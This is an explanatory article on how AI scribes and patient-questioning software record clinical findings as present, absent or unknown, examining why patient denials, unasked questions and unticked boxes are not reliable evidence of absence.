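# Present, Absent or Unknown: How Automated Clinical History-Taking Records What Patients Do Not Have and What Nobody Established

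## What a clinical history records and how software takes one

Automated clinical history-taking uses software to turn what patients say about their health into a medical record. Some programs record an ordinary consultation and draft the doctor's note from it. Others question the patient directly, often before a clinician is involved. The record covers symptoms, illnesses, medicines and allergies, and can mark each as present, absent, or unknown if nobody found out. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists who were not in the room act on these entries, so it matters that the record distinguishes absent from unknown.

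### The clinical history

A clinical history is the part of a medical assessment that comes from asking questions rather than examining the patient or running tests. The online medical reference AMBOSS's *Medical history* divides it into the chief concern (what brought the patient in), the history of the present illness, past illnesses together with medicines and allergies, family history, social history, and a review of systems, which is a series of screening questions. How much a clinician collects depends on the visit. In an emergency, there may only be time for the chief concern and a short account of the present illness.

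Another reference work, StatPearls (2026), reports that a thorough history can lead to the correct diagnosis in up to 74% of cases. That figure comes from a 1986 study of breathless patients, so it may not apply to other complaints. Some parts of the history matter more for treatment than for diagnosis. Clinicians ask about allergies because a drug the patient is allergic to can kill. They ask about relatives because illnesses such as coronary artery disease and diabetes run in families.

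StatPearls cites an assessment of 134 experienced primary care physicians, who frequently left out important components of the history. Records with some blank items are therefore normal, with or without software.

### Pertinent negatives and the review of systems

Clinicians record the complaints a patient has and some that the patient does not have. A pertinent negative is a finding whose absence is worth recording because it bears on the diagnosis. Chest pain, for example, can come from a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, a chest infection or a strained muscle. A swollen leg makes a clot more likely, because such clots often form in the leg veins, while fever and cough suggest infection. If the patient has none of these symptoms, the clinician records their absence, which makes a clot and an infection less likely. The clinician would not normally record the absence of a toothache,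 because it does not help explain the chest pain.

Which findings are pertinent varies from patient to patient. StatPearls gives the example of a patient with a cough who is receiving chemotherapy for breast cancer. Because chemotherapy weakens the immune system, the clinician has to consider a wider range of causes than in a healthy person with the same cough, so more absences are worth recording.

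A written negative also shows that somebody asked. If a note on chest pain does not mention the legs, a later reader cannot tell whether they were normal or the subject never came up. Clinical notes often record a negative with the verb "denies", as in "denies leg swelling", which means only that the patient said no and does not imply that the patient is lying.

Many negatives come from the review of systems, in which the clinician asks about symptoms in each organ system in turn. NursingCenter's *Pocket Card Health History* (2024) lists, for the endocrine system, intolerance of heat or cold, excessive sweating, and unusual thirst, hunger or urination; for the blood, it lists anaemia and easy bruising or bleeding. The aim is to catch symptoms the patient has not volunteered. Under the card's instructions, the clinician moves any symptom related to the main complaint into the history of the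 present illness.

A thorough review covers ten or more body systems, according to *Clinical Framework*, a template published online. Few clinicians ask every question on such a list, and they are not supposed to. Skyscape's nursing text *Fundamental Review 3-1* advises nurses to leave out questions that do not apply and add others as the conversation goes on. Even a well-run review therefore leaves some questions unasked.

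### AI scribes and programs that question patients

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, whereas dictation software takes down only what the doctor chooses to dictate. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, reviewed how AI scribes work and described a chain in which each stage has access only to the output of the previous one.

A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop first picks up the voices and the noise of the room, and the device converts the signal into numbers. The recording misses anything that nobody says aloud, such as a shake of the head. Speech-recognition software then produces a transcript by choosing the words that best fit the signal, and other software labels each stretch of speech as the doctor's, the patient's or someone else's. If a label is wrong, the doctor's question can be recorded as the patient's statement.

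The next step is extraction, which means working out which symptoms and conditions came up in the conversation and whether the patient has each one. An extraction system does this as a separate step and produces a list. In the products that Kuhn describes, a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text that can read and write it) turns the transcript directly into a finished draft, filtering and condensing as it writes. The model makes its decisions about what the patient has and does not have while writing, so nobody sees them in a separate list, and the draft reads just as smoothly when they are wrong.

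The draft then goes to the clinician, who edits and signs it and is responsible for its content from then on. This is the only stage with independent access to the consultation, through the clinician's memory, but it is a weak check on missing material. Kuhn points out that a draft without a pertinent negative may give no sign that anything is missing. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, names a missed warning symptom in the history of the present illness as a plausible failure of these tools.

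Other programs question patients directly, on a phone, tablet or website, and compile the answers into a history for a clinician to read or for their own advice. StatPearls cites studies of such tools in primary care and emergency departments, and warns that very long question sets can produce histories that no longer fit the reason for the visit. Their advantage over scribes is that they can keep an exact list of the questions they asked, whereas a scribe has to work out from a transcript what the doctor never raised.

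### How widely clinicians and patients use them

Scribes are now common, though estimates of how common vary widely. In the United States, Doximity, an online network for medical professionals, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes, up from 20% the previous spring. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in early 2026, 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category wider than scribes. Use has probably grown since. In Doximity's winter survey, 63% of physicians used AI for some purpose, and 74% of those users did so at least daily, or about 47% of all respondents. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reported in November that more than half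 of the physicians in a newer Doximity survey used AI daily.

Hospitals have bought the tools faster than individual physicians have started using them. By June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals that use the Epic record system had adopted a scribe, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent organisation had installed a scribe or was installing one, so the figure measures availability more than use.

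Estimates of how many British GPs use AI scribes conflict. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025 and found that 40% were using a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. A month earlier, *Ambient AI in primary care* had found 14% among 1,003 GPs. One month of growth cannot explain the gap. The two surveys recruited through different online panels. The sample in Derksen and colleagues' survey had too many young and male doctors, but reweighting by sex and role raised the estimate slightly, to 43%. The paper also cites a Nuffield Trust survey in which 28% of 2,108 respondents used AI tools of any sort, which makes 40% for scribes alone look high for 2025.

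Surveys of doctors are a poor way to measure the use of programs that question patients, since a patient may use one before any doctor is involved. Health services plan to use these programs widely. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported that the government's ten-year health plan for England adds an AI tool called "My NHS GP" to the NHS app to handle non-urgent enquiries.

### Present, absent and unknown

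Each item in a clinical record has a status, whether a person or software writes the record. An item is present if the patient has the symptom or condition, and absent if the patient does not have it or is recorded as not having it. It is unknown if the consultation did not establish either, for example because nobody asked or the patient could not say.

"Present" and "absent" describe the patient, whereas "unknown" means that nobody established whether the patient has a finding, such as a swollen leg. "Unknown" also differs from "possible", because a doctor who writes that a patient may have angina has made a tentative judgement, while an unknown item has no judgement behind it. The difference between unknown and absent affects what the next clinician does. A clinician who reads that a patient's allergies are unknown can ask about them before prescribing, but one who reads that the patient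 has no allergies has no reason to ask.

Two errors can cause an item to be wrongly recorded as absent. One is treating unknown as absent, so that an item nobody established appears as a negative. Kuhn lists overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns among the faults of machine-written drafts. Notes on chest pain very often include a line such as "no sweating", and a model that has learned this pattern may add the line even when nothing in the conversation supports it.

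The other confusion is treating a patient's "no" as proof that a condition is absent. StatPearls notes that patients withhold information for fear of judgement or legal trouble, and that some do not think of a condition they have as an illness. A person who reports no medical problems but takes several vitamin supplements may turn out to have had weight-loss surgery and to have high cholesterol and sleep apnoea.

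A record that separates unasked questions from negatives can still confuse a patient's denial of a symptom with its absence. The *Clinical Framework* template offers three marks for each organ system: positive, negative and not asked. The third mark keeps unasked questions from being recorded as negatives, which many forms fail to do. But the clinician is supposed to mark a system negative when the patient denies all the relevant symptoms, and the record then does not show that the entry rests on the patient's word.

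### A chest-pain consultation

An invented consultation illustrates both confusions. A patient comes to a clinic with chest pain, and an AI scribe records the consultation. The doctor asks about breathlessness, and the patient says "no". The doctor then asks, "Any fever, cough or leg swelling?" and the patient answers, "No, no cough". Sweating never comes up. The doctor asks about allergies, but a passing trolley drowns out the reply, and the conversation moves on. When the doctor asks about heart disease in the family, the patient says, "I was adopted". The patient first says "no" to a question about palpitations, but a few minutes later, while talking about something else, adds, "my heart did race on the stairs".

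A careless note could turn all of this into six tidy negatives.

| Topic | Careless note | What the consultation established |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | No breathlessness | The patient said no |
| Fever, cough, leg swelling | No fever, cough or leg swelling | The patient said no to cough; fever and leg swelling are unknown, because the answer is unclear |
| Sweating | No sweating | Unknown: the doctor did not ask |
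| Allergies | No known allergies | Unknown: nobody heard the answer |
| Family history of heart disease | No family history of heart disease | Unknown: the patient has no information about birth relatives |
| Palpitations | No palpitations | Present: the patient first said no, then described a racing heart on the stairs |

The six lines cover eight items, because one question asked about three. The patient plainly said no to two, breathlessness and cough. Five are unknown, and the last is present. Some readers would take the first "no" in "No, no cough" to cover fever and leg swelling too, and the patient may well have meant that. The doctor could have settled this with one more question, and until somebody asks it, unknown is the safer entry. The racing heart may just be from the effort of climbing, but that is for the doctor to judge, and recording "no palpitations" would remove the reason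 to consider it.

A doctor reading the careless lines the next day would see a patient with chest pain, no worrying features and no drug allergies, and would have little reason to check any of it. The line on breathlessness is the closest to being right, because the doctor asked and the patient answered clearly. But the later remark about the stairs gives some reason to ask again, since a person whose heart raced on the way up may also have been short of breath.

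## When a patient says no: denial and absence

After the chest-pain consultation, most clinicians would have written "No breathlessness", as the careless note did. They would be inferring this from the patient's "no", and that inference can fail at several points.

### The steps from "no" to absent

For any symptom or condition X, the full argument goes:

1. The clinician asked the patient about X.
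2. The patient understood the question.
3. The patient knows whether they have X.
4. The patient was willing to give a true answer.
5. The patient said no.
6. Therefore, X is absent.

The argument is valid, so if all five premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The clinician, or anyone who plays back a recording, can hear whether premises 1 and 5 are true. Premises 2, 3 and 4 concern the patient's mind, and a clinician in a hurry takes them for granted.

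A patient who misunderstands a question about breathlessness and says no may still be right. Readers of the record need to know what share of "no" answers are correct, which epidemiologists call the negative predictive value. This is easily confused with the share of people with a condition who deny it. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about a condition that 10 of them have. Five of those 10 wrongly say no, and everyone without the condition correctly says no. Half of the people with the condition have denied it, yet 990 of the 995 "no" answers, or 99.5%, are correct.

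### Understanding the question

The wording of a question can lead patients to say "no" when they have something to report. *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with 20 family doctors and 224 patients in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. The patients listed their concerns in a survey before the visit, and the researchers videotaped the visits. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctor to ask later patients, once they had explained their main concern, either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else".

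Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns (those patients had listed but that never came up in the visit). Asking about "anything else" had no clear effect. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and only 53% said yes to "anything". Because doctors were randomly assigned one of the two questions, the wording is the likely cause of the gap. Neither question made visits longer.

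In the US government summary *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, Heritage attributes the effect to "any" hinting that the doctor expects a "no". Doctors often phrase a review of systems the same way: "Any fever? Any chest pain?" But the experiment tested an open invitation to raise concerns. A named symptom gives the patient something definite to check, so the effect on symptom questions may be smaller.

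Patients can also take a question more narrowly than the doctor meant it. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, studied 144 videotaped visits and found that patients' answers were biased against problems related to an existing diagnosis. A patient with long-standing diabetes whose feet have gone numb might say there is nothing else, because the diabetes is not new. Patients may also not know a word in the question. Even experienced clinicians frequently use jargon, according to *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine*, and a patient who has never heard the word "palpitations" may say no to it while having a racing heart. Ordinary words can mislead too, because some people having a heart attack feel pressure or tightness that they would not call pain.

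Doctors often save time by naming several symptoms in one question, as with fever, cough and leg swelling in the chest-pain consultation. Taken literally, a "no" covers all three, because a patient with any one of them should say yes. But the patient has to remember and check all three, and may answer only for the last or the most worrying. Using "and" instead of "or" is worse, because a patient with a fever and no cough can truthfully say no to "Do you have fever and cough?" If the note then reads "no fever, no cough", it is wrong about the fever. A "no" to a question about one symptom is therefore better evidence than a "no" to a list, and this difference is lost when the note records the answer to a list as separate negatives.

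Negative questions are riskier still. If a doctor asks "You have no pain?", an English speaker without pain will usually say "no". A Japanese, Korean or Mandarin speaker without pain will usually reply with a word for "yes" or "right", agreeing with the doctor's statement. A patient who carries this habit into English may say "yes" to mean that there is no pain. More dangerously, the patient may say "no" to mean "that's wrong, I do have pain", which an English-speaking doctor would hear as a denial. English has no special word for contradicting a negative, like French "si" or German "doch", so even two native speakers can misunderstand a bare "yes". The doctor can avoid the problem by asking "Do you have pain?"

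### Knowing the answer

People usually know whether their head hurts at the moment. They are less reliable about diagnoses, dates and events from years ago.

*Comparison of health measures between survey self-reports and electronic health records* compared what participants in a US military study said about 39 conditions with their Veterans Health Administration records. Agreement that a condition was present was low, ranging from 6.4% for less common forms of hepatitis to 56.3% for high blood pressure. Agreement that a condition was absent was much higher, from 78.3% for depression to 99.7% for kidney failure.

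The high figures for absence partly reflect how rare the conditions are, so they support trusting a "no" less than they seem to. Hardly anyone has kidney failure, so nearly everyone who says no is right, even if the few who have it don't know it. Depression is much more common, and agreement on its absence was the lowest of all. The records are also an imperfect check, since a veteran may have received a diagnosis from a doctor outside the system.

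Smith, Chu and colleagues (2008), in *Challenges of self-reported medical conditions and electronic medical records*, made a similar comparison for 38 conditions in the US military. They suggest several reasons for mismatches: poor communication between patient and clinician, patients diagnosing themselves when nobody has explained their symptoms, and limited understanding of health information. Poor communication can lead patients to honestly deny a condition they have, because they cannot report a diagnosis that no doctor ever explained.

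Patients may also say no because they have forgotten. Kristensen and Irgens, in *Maternal reproductive history*, compared what Norwegian mothers remembered about earlier pregnancies with records made at the time. Only 73.5% of mothers with a documented pregnancy loss reported one, and mothers were especially likely to leave out early losses. Some may have preferred not to mention a loss, so forgetting may not explain every omission.

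Patients can also be confidently wrong about dates. *Accuracy of Self‐Reported Cervical Screening Status Among Pregnant Women* compares women's own accounts with Australia's national screening register. For 80% of the women, the two agreed on whether they needed a test. But 28% of the women who needed one believed they were up to date. A clinician who accepted their answers would have missed the chance to screen them.

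### Willingness to answer

Suicidal thoughts are a clear example of something a patient may knowingly hide. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, read the hospital charts of 76 patients who took their own lives as inpatients or immediately after discharge. In 50 charts, staff had noted what the patient last said about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those patients had denied having them. Staff wrote these notes before they knew the outcome, so hindsight did not influence them.

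The 78% is a share of the patients who died, and Busch and colleagues had no comparison group of survivors, so it does not give the chance that a particular denial is false. A death also does not prove that the earlier denial was a lie. According to the charts, patients' conditions changed a great deal within a single week, so some patients may have answered truthfully and felt differently hours later. Even when all the premises of the argument above hold, then, the "no" only establishes that X was absent at the time the patient was talking about.

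Other studies disagree about how much the answer reveals. *Predictors of suicide in the patient population* (Fosse, Ryberg and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,976 patients admitted to a psychiatric ward in Norway. The 40 who later died by suicide had scored higher at admission on suicidal thoughts and on wishing to be dead than 120 matched patients, so a "no" was somewhat reassuring in that ward. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,000 referrals to psychiatry in Scotland and found only a very weak link between suicidal thoughts and suicide. Suicidal thoughts were present in 76.4% of emergency cases, so the answer could do little to distinguish patients who would die by suicide from those who would not.

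Clinicians often have other evidence to weigh against a denial. Busch and colleagues found signs of severe anxiety or agitation in the final week for 79% of the 76 patients, although the researchers rating the charts knew how each case had ended. Berman, in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, examined the records of 157 people who died by suicide, including patients who had denied suicidal thoughts when last asked and patients who had admitted them. Most of the 157 had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, and most had current anxiety or agitation.

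A denial can also affect where the patient goes next. Psychiatric News (2018) reported on 128 survivors of self-inflicted gunshot wounds at a trauma centre in Tennessee. Of these, 29% said they had not attempted suicide. In about 40% of those cases, the psychiatric consultation raised suspicions, for example because a witness gave a different account. Patients who denied an attempt were more than ten times as likely as the others to go home rather than into inpatient care. Some of the wounds were presumably accidents, so some of these discharges were right.

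Researchers can check answers about drug use more directly, with a urine test. In *Validity of self-reported substance use*, researchers in Iran tested about 1,000 people, some from a youth study and some from primary care. Of those whose urine contained opioids, only 39.4% in the youth study and 50% in primary care had reported using any in the past 72 hours. The test may detect slightly earlier use, so a few of these denials could be true. But earlier use cannot explain the 42% and 35% who denied taking any opioids in the past year. Some may have misunderstood rather than lied, if they took a painkiller containing codeine and did not think of it as drug use. The percentages are rough because only about 33 people in each setting tested positive.

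Two studies of stimulant use seem to disagree on how far to trust a denial. In *Crystal methamphetamine use in British Columbia, Canada*, which covered 877 people who used harm reduction services, 65% of those who denied recent use tested negative. In *Testing for amphetamine-type stimulant (ATS) use*, a study of young sex workers in Cambodia, the figure was 98.2%.

Honesty explains little of the gap. Among people with a positive test, 86% admitted recent use in Canada and 89.3% did in Cambodia. What differed was how common the drug was: 77% of the Canadian group tested positive, against 14% of the Cambodian group. If *p* is the share of people who have the item, *a* the share of those who admit it, and *b* the share of people without it who say no, then

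share of "no" answers that are right = *b*(1 − *p*) / [*b*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]

In the Canadian study, *a* and *b* were both 0.86 and *p* was 0.77, which gives 65%. Changing only *p* to 0.14 raises the result to 97%, close to the Cambodian figure. A "no" from equally honest people is therefore much less likely to be true in a group where most people have the item.

### Patients who say they cannot be pregnant

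A woman may deny a pregnancy because she does not know about it or does not want to disclose it. Her answer is easy to check, and it matters because pregnancy affects which drugs and scans are safe.

Early evidence suggested that a woman's denial does not reliably rule out pregnancy. In 1989 Ramoska, Sacchetti and Nepp tested women in a US emergency department and found that some who had said there was no chance of pregnancy were pregnant. Doust (2012), in *A is for aphorism*, gives the share as 7%, while Maimonides EM's *POTD*, a post on a hospital teaching blog, gives 11.5%; the two may be counting slightly different groups of women. In 1994 Stengel, Seaberg and MacLeod found unrecognised pregnancies in 6.3% of 161 consecutive female emergency patients, and in 13% of those with abdominal or pelvic complaints.

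Later results were much better. Strote and Chen (2006) found one pregnancy among the patients who had answered no to two screening questions. Minnerop, Garra and colleagues (2011), in *Patient history and physician suspicion accurately exclude pregnancy*, found no pregnancies among the women who said pregnancy was impossible.

| Study | Who took the test | Pregnant, of all tested | Pregnant, of those who said no |
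|---|---|---|---|
| Ramoska and colleagues, 1989 | 208 emergency patients | 33% | 7% or 11.5% |
| Mead, 1994 | 326 hospital workers who had said no | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Strote and Chen, 2006 | 474 emergency patients | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Minnerop and colleagues, 2011 | 377 emergency patients | 12% | 0% |

Part of the improvement comes from who was in the studies. A third of the 1989 patients were pregnant, whereas Strote and Chen left out women with documented pregnancies, and by the formula above, excluding them should lower the number of false denials. Home testing probably also helped. According to Maimonides EM, nearly 15% of the 1989 patients came in mainly because of a possible pregnancy, compared with under 1% of those in 2006, which suggests that by then more women had tested themselves first. The form of the question may also have mattered. Minnerop and colleagues let women choose between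 "impossible", "possible" and "definite", so an unsure woman did not have to say no. Of those who chose "possible", 4.7% were pregnant.

The hospital workers in the table show how a careful "no" can still be wrong. *Ability of History Taking Alone to Identify Early Pregnancies* (Mead, 1994) describes a measles vaccination campaign in Vermont. Staff explained that pregnant women should not have the vaccine, asked each woman whether she was pregnant, and had her sign a statement that she did not believe she was. Three of the 326 women who then took a test were pregnant. Two of the three had been unable to give an exact date for their last period. Mead suspected that some of the three had doubts and took part to get the test.

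Teenagers may have more reason to hide a pregnancy. *Teen pregnancy part 1*, an article for clinicians, cites a study of pregnant patients aged 16 or under in a hospital emergency department. Fewer than 10% of those staff diagnosed had mentioned the possibility on arrival, and 10.5% denied having had sex. In 68% of the cases staff missed, the chart had no menstrual or sexual history, so perhaps nobody asked.

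Experts draw different conclusions from these results. Minnerop and colleagues suggest that routine testing before scans and medication may be unnecessary. Doust recommends testing even when suspicion is very low, mainly because a missed ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, can kill. Doust calculates that even if 99% of denials are right, a GP who does one pregnancy test a day will see about three unexpected positives a year. Both positions fit the data but differ over how much risk to accept, and a 99% reliable "no" may be good enough for some decisions but not others.

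### When the patient is the only source

There is a good case for simply accepting most denials. No test shows whether a patient feels sick, itchy or dizzy, so the patient's "no" is the best evidence available, and a clinician who refused to rely on it could hardly take a history. Treating every "no" as unknown would also remove the distinction between a patient who answered and one whom nobody asked.

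The studies above probably make patients look less reliable than they are. Researchers can only check answers where a test or record exists, so they have studied diagnoses, drug use and pregnancy, which patients may not know about or may have reasons to hide. Few people have a reason to hide a symptom such as itching, and they can tell whether they have it without a test. The error rate for denials of opioid use is therefore a poor guide to the error rate for denials of nausea.

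The case for treating a denial as absence is weaker for past symptoms, which patients forget, and for symptoms that have consequences if reported. A patient may play down chest pain to avoid a hospital stay, or deny blackouts to keep a driving licence. The wording of the question affects answers about every symptom, including those that only the patient can feel.

### The debate over "denies"

Some patients dislike seeing the word "denies" in their notes. Axios' *Language in medical records may be due for an update* (2022) reported on a *BMJ* analysis by researchers at The Healthcare Improvement Studies Institute in the UK, who argued that the word can sound judgmental or doubtful. One patient who had seen a doctor's notes objected, "I did not deny these things. I said I didn't feel them."

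In everyday English, people deny accusations, so the patient's reaction is understandable. More patients now read their own notes, and a word that clinicians regard as neutral can damage their trust. The defence of "denies" is that one word tells the reader that somebody raised the subject, the patient answered no, and the clinician is reporting the answer without vouching for it.

"Reports no leg swelling" keeps nearly all of this. It shows that the patient is the source and what the patient said. It is slightly less clear that the clinician asked, because patients can also volunteer that their legs are fine. A writer can add "when asked" to make that clear. Shortening the line to "no leg swelling" loses the source, because the finding could equally come from the patient's answer or from an examination of the legs.

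Replacing the verb may not remove the suggestion of doubt. The Center for Health Care Strategies, a US health policy organisation, discusses a note in which a patient "states" she has been in pain for 24 hours but does not appear to be in pain now. A reader could conclude that the pain has passed, that the patient exaggerated, or that the writer never believed her. "States" is a neutral verb, and the doubt comes from the contrast with what the clinician saw. Any wording that attributes a statement to the patient can suggest doubt, particularly if the writer attributes only the statements they distrust. Attributing all of a patient's answers in the same way would weaken that suggestion.

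### Keeping the source beside the status

A record can store the source of each status separately instead of relying on the verb. "Leg swelling: absent" would then come with "patient's answer" or "examination", along with the date. A doctor who suspects a clot would examine the legs if the source was the patient's answer, but might not need to if it was an examination. Before a scan, "pregnancy: absent" is more reliable if it comes from a test than if it comes from a woman who was unsure of her dates.

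Recording the source also helps when two entries disagree. If a patient says no to leg swelling on Monday and a nurse finds a swollen leg on Tuesday, a record with sources shows that either the patient was mistaken or the leg swelled overnight. Without sources, a reader sees two contradictory entries and has to guess which is right. *Cannabis use and glutamate across the psychosis spectrum*, a small study that compared people's answers with urine tests, counted two people who denied using cannabis but tested positive as infrequent users. The study could make that correction because it kept the answers separate from the test results.

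Stating the source of each finding clutters the note, and a clinician with ten minutes per patient will not want to read "according to the patient" repeatedly. Software can store the source in a separate field and show it on request. An AI scribe that keeps its transcript could also link each negative finding to the question and answer behind it, so that a reader who doubts "no fever" can check whether the patient was asked about fever alone or about three symptoms at once.

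## The kinds of unknown: not asked, not answered, not heard, not known

An AI scribe can link a finding to a question and an answer only if the conversation contained both. In the chest-pain consultation, five of the eight items had no usable answer. All five are unknown, but what the next doctor should do about each depends on why the answer is missing.

### Reasons and next steps

| Reason | Example | Next step |
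|---|---|---|
| Not asked | The doctor never raises sweating | Ask |
| Asked but not answered | The patient replies "No, no cough" to a question about three symptoms | Ask again, one symptom at a time |
| Answered but not captured | A trolley drowns out the reply about allergies | Check the recording, then ask again if necessary |
| Patient does not know | An adopted patient has no family history | Try another source, such as old records, a relative or a test |
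| Answers conflict | A patient denies ever fainting, and his wife describes a faint last week | Clarify with both of them |
| Not applicable | A form asks whether chest pain spreads to the arm, and the patient has no chest pain | None |

An open question such as "How have you been?" does not ask about any particular symptom, so if a patient answers it without mentioning nausea, the right entry for nausea is "not asked". Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013), in *How experiences become data*, compared ways of questioning people in two drug trials in South Africa and Tanzania. Trial staff asked each person a general question about health, then went straight through a checklist of symptoms and illnesses. In Tanzania, the general question produced 285 items of medical history and the checklist another 245, an increase of 86%. Patients there seemed to under-report nausea and vomiting until staff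 named them.

The additional history made little difference to those trials, since it did not change anyone's eligibility. A summary by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, also found that open questions tend to bring out the more severe or bothersome symptoms. But in some studies, patients mentioned even severe symptoms only when asked about them directly.

Software can leave a question out for thousands of people at once. *Variation in global COVID-19 symptoms by geography and by chronic disease* used data from an online symptom survey that added questions about loss of appetite, chest pain, itchy eyes and joint pain 20 days after the study's data began. By then, 35,490 people had taken part without being asked about these symptoms. The researchers excluded those people when analysing the four symptoms. Counting their missing answers as "no" would have made the symptoms look rarer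 than they were.

A patient who hears a question and gives no clear answer may have misunderstood it or may not want to reply. Plainer words can fix a misunderstanding. A patient who refuses may answer later, for instance after a relative leaves the room or the doctor explains why the question matters.

When a scribe misses an answer, such as a shake of the head, the doctor may remember it and fill the gap while checking the draft.

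Conflicting answers make an item unknown only if nothing in the consultation settles the matter. The patient who first denied palpitations and then described a racing heart settled it, so that item was present. Paper forms don't allow for follow-up questions. *Converting from face-to-face to postal follow-up and its effects on participant retention* lists 322 errors in 60 patient questionnaires. In 74 of these, the patient ticked "no" for a symptom and then rated how much it bothered them. Some patients may not have had the symptom and rated it as no bother, while others may have had it. In four more, the patient ticked both "yes" and "no".

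### Unknown and possible

A doctor who suspects angina will usually order a test or treat it as a precaution, while one who has never asked about chest pain on exertion needs to ask. If the record marks both cases "uncertain", a reader can't tell which step the patient needs, or whether a doctor suspected angina.

When a patient is unsure about a condition, it can belong in the record as either unknown or possible. The Ottawa Hospital's *Pre-Op Health History* (2017), a questionnaire for people awaiting surgery, offers "yes", "no" and "not sure" for each condition, with space for comments. A patient who ticks "not sure" beside heart problems may have no idea, in which case the item is unknown. Another may remember a doctor mentioning a murmur years ago, which gives the surgical team a reason to suspect one and record it as possible. Both patients tick the same box, so the team has to rely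 on the comments to tell the two cases apart.

### When silence can mean no

Records leave out far more than they contain, so readers need a rule for interpreting what is missing. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977, published 1978) named two such rules. A fact that a database neither contains nor implies is treated as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption.

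Reiter's example of a closed world is an airline's database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a user can conclude that the flight does not connect them. Formally, the closed-world assumption adds "not *P*" for every simple fact *P* that does not follow from the database *DB*. The airline then needs to store only the routes it flies, which saves a great deal of space because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones.

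The assumption is sound only if the database has no gaps. Reiter illustrates this with a table of teachers and the students they teach. If nobody knows whether a certain teacher teaches a certain student, leaving the pair out would wrongly imply that the teacher does not. Medical records have many such gaps.

Closed-world reasoning mishandles possible conditions as well as unknown ones, because it breaks down when a record contains an "or". Reiter considers a database that holds "*P* or *Q*" but neither fact separately. Since neither *P* nor *Q* follows from the database, the rule adds "not *P*" and "not *Q*", which together contradict the original statement. Doctors often write statements like this. If a note gives the cause of a pain as either angina or acid reflux, a program that applied the rule strictly would conclude that it is neither.

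Some parts of a medical record come close to a closed world. Nurses on a hospital ward log each dose they give, so a missing entry is good evidence that the patient did not get the drug. The same is true of a medication list that a pharmacist has just reviewed with the patient, as long as the pharmacist asked about everything the list is supposed to cover. If they discussed only prescriptions, the list is not evidence that the patient takes no herbal remedies. A list also goes out of date, so a reader needs to know when someone last confirmed that it was complete.

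A doctor asks about only a few of the hundreds of symptoms a patient could have, so a symptom nobody mentioned should stay unknown, even though silence can count as weak evidence in a probability model. A doctor who ends a review of systems with "all other systems negative" instead marks every symptom they didn't ask about as absent.

### Boxes that nobody ticked

MIT Health's *Patient Health History* (2019), a form for patients, lists conditions from anaemia to thyroid problems with one box beside each. A patient may leave the epilepsy box empty because they don't have epilepsy, because they stopped reading before reaching it, or because they don't want to mention it. A clinic that reads every empty box as "no" makes the closed-world assumption about a list the patient may not have finished.

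Other forms make the ambiguity explicit. In its *OB/GYN New Patient Intake*, UW Medicine tells patients to leave blank any question they cannot answer or feel uncomfortable answering, so a blank can mean either ignorance or refusal. The dental software company Planet DDS offers "yes", "no" and blank. According to its documentation, a blank can mean "does not apply" or "patient did not answer", though only the second needs a follow-up question.

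Staff who fill in forms for patients face the same problem. Clinicea's *Why are there no checkboxes in Casesheets* explains that the company leaves tick boxes out of its record software because a doctor who runs out of time to ask about diabetes would leave the box unticked, and the record would then show a patient without diabetes.

Survey researchers have measured how much people leave out when they only have to tick what applies. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* describes an experiment with 4,581 US adults. Half the participants saw lists of unwelcome experiences and ticked those that had happened to them, while the other half answered yes or no to each one. The yes/no format produced higher figures for all twelve items, by 8 percentage points on average. For example, 52% said yes to having been overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman,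 but 36% ticked it on a list.

Pew argues that the higher figures are more accurate because people have little reason to invent embarrassing or unpleasant events. If so, many unticked boxes were wrong. Of every 100 people given the list, 64 left the overcharging box empty, and about a quarter of those 64 had been overcharged. Being denied coverage by a health insurer was rarer. The higher figure was 19% and the list figure was 13%, so about 7% of the empty boxes were wrong. People may be more likely to report a symptom to their doctor than a bad repair bill to a pollster, so the error on medical forms could be smaller.

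*Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options* (2025), by Kaplan, Yu and Williams of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports the same pattern with other topics. Among 1,008 people, the yes/no format raised the share of items endorsed by between 3 and 15 percentage points, depending on the topic, and took about 25 seconds longer.

Their data also show that an empty tick list can mean different things on different questions, and that the meaning can't be determined from the list alone. One question was about phone apps people had used to buy things. When it was a tick list, 14.9% ticked nothing. When it was a series of yes/no questions, 16.0% said no to every app and only 1.0% skipped the whole question, so nearly all the empty lists probably meant "none of these". Another question was about how people had looked for work, and 4.8% ticked nothing. In the yes/no version,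 only 0.8% said no to everything, while 5.3% skipped the question, so most of the empty lists were probably missing answers.

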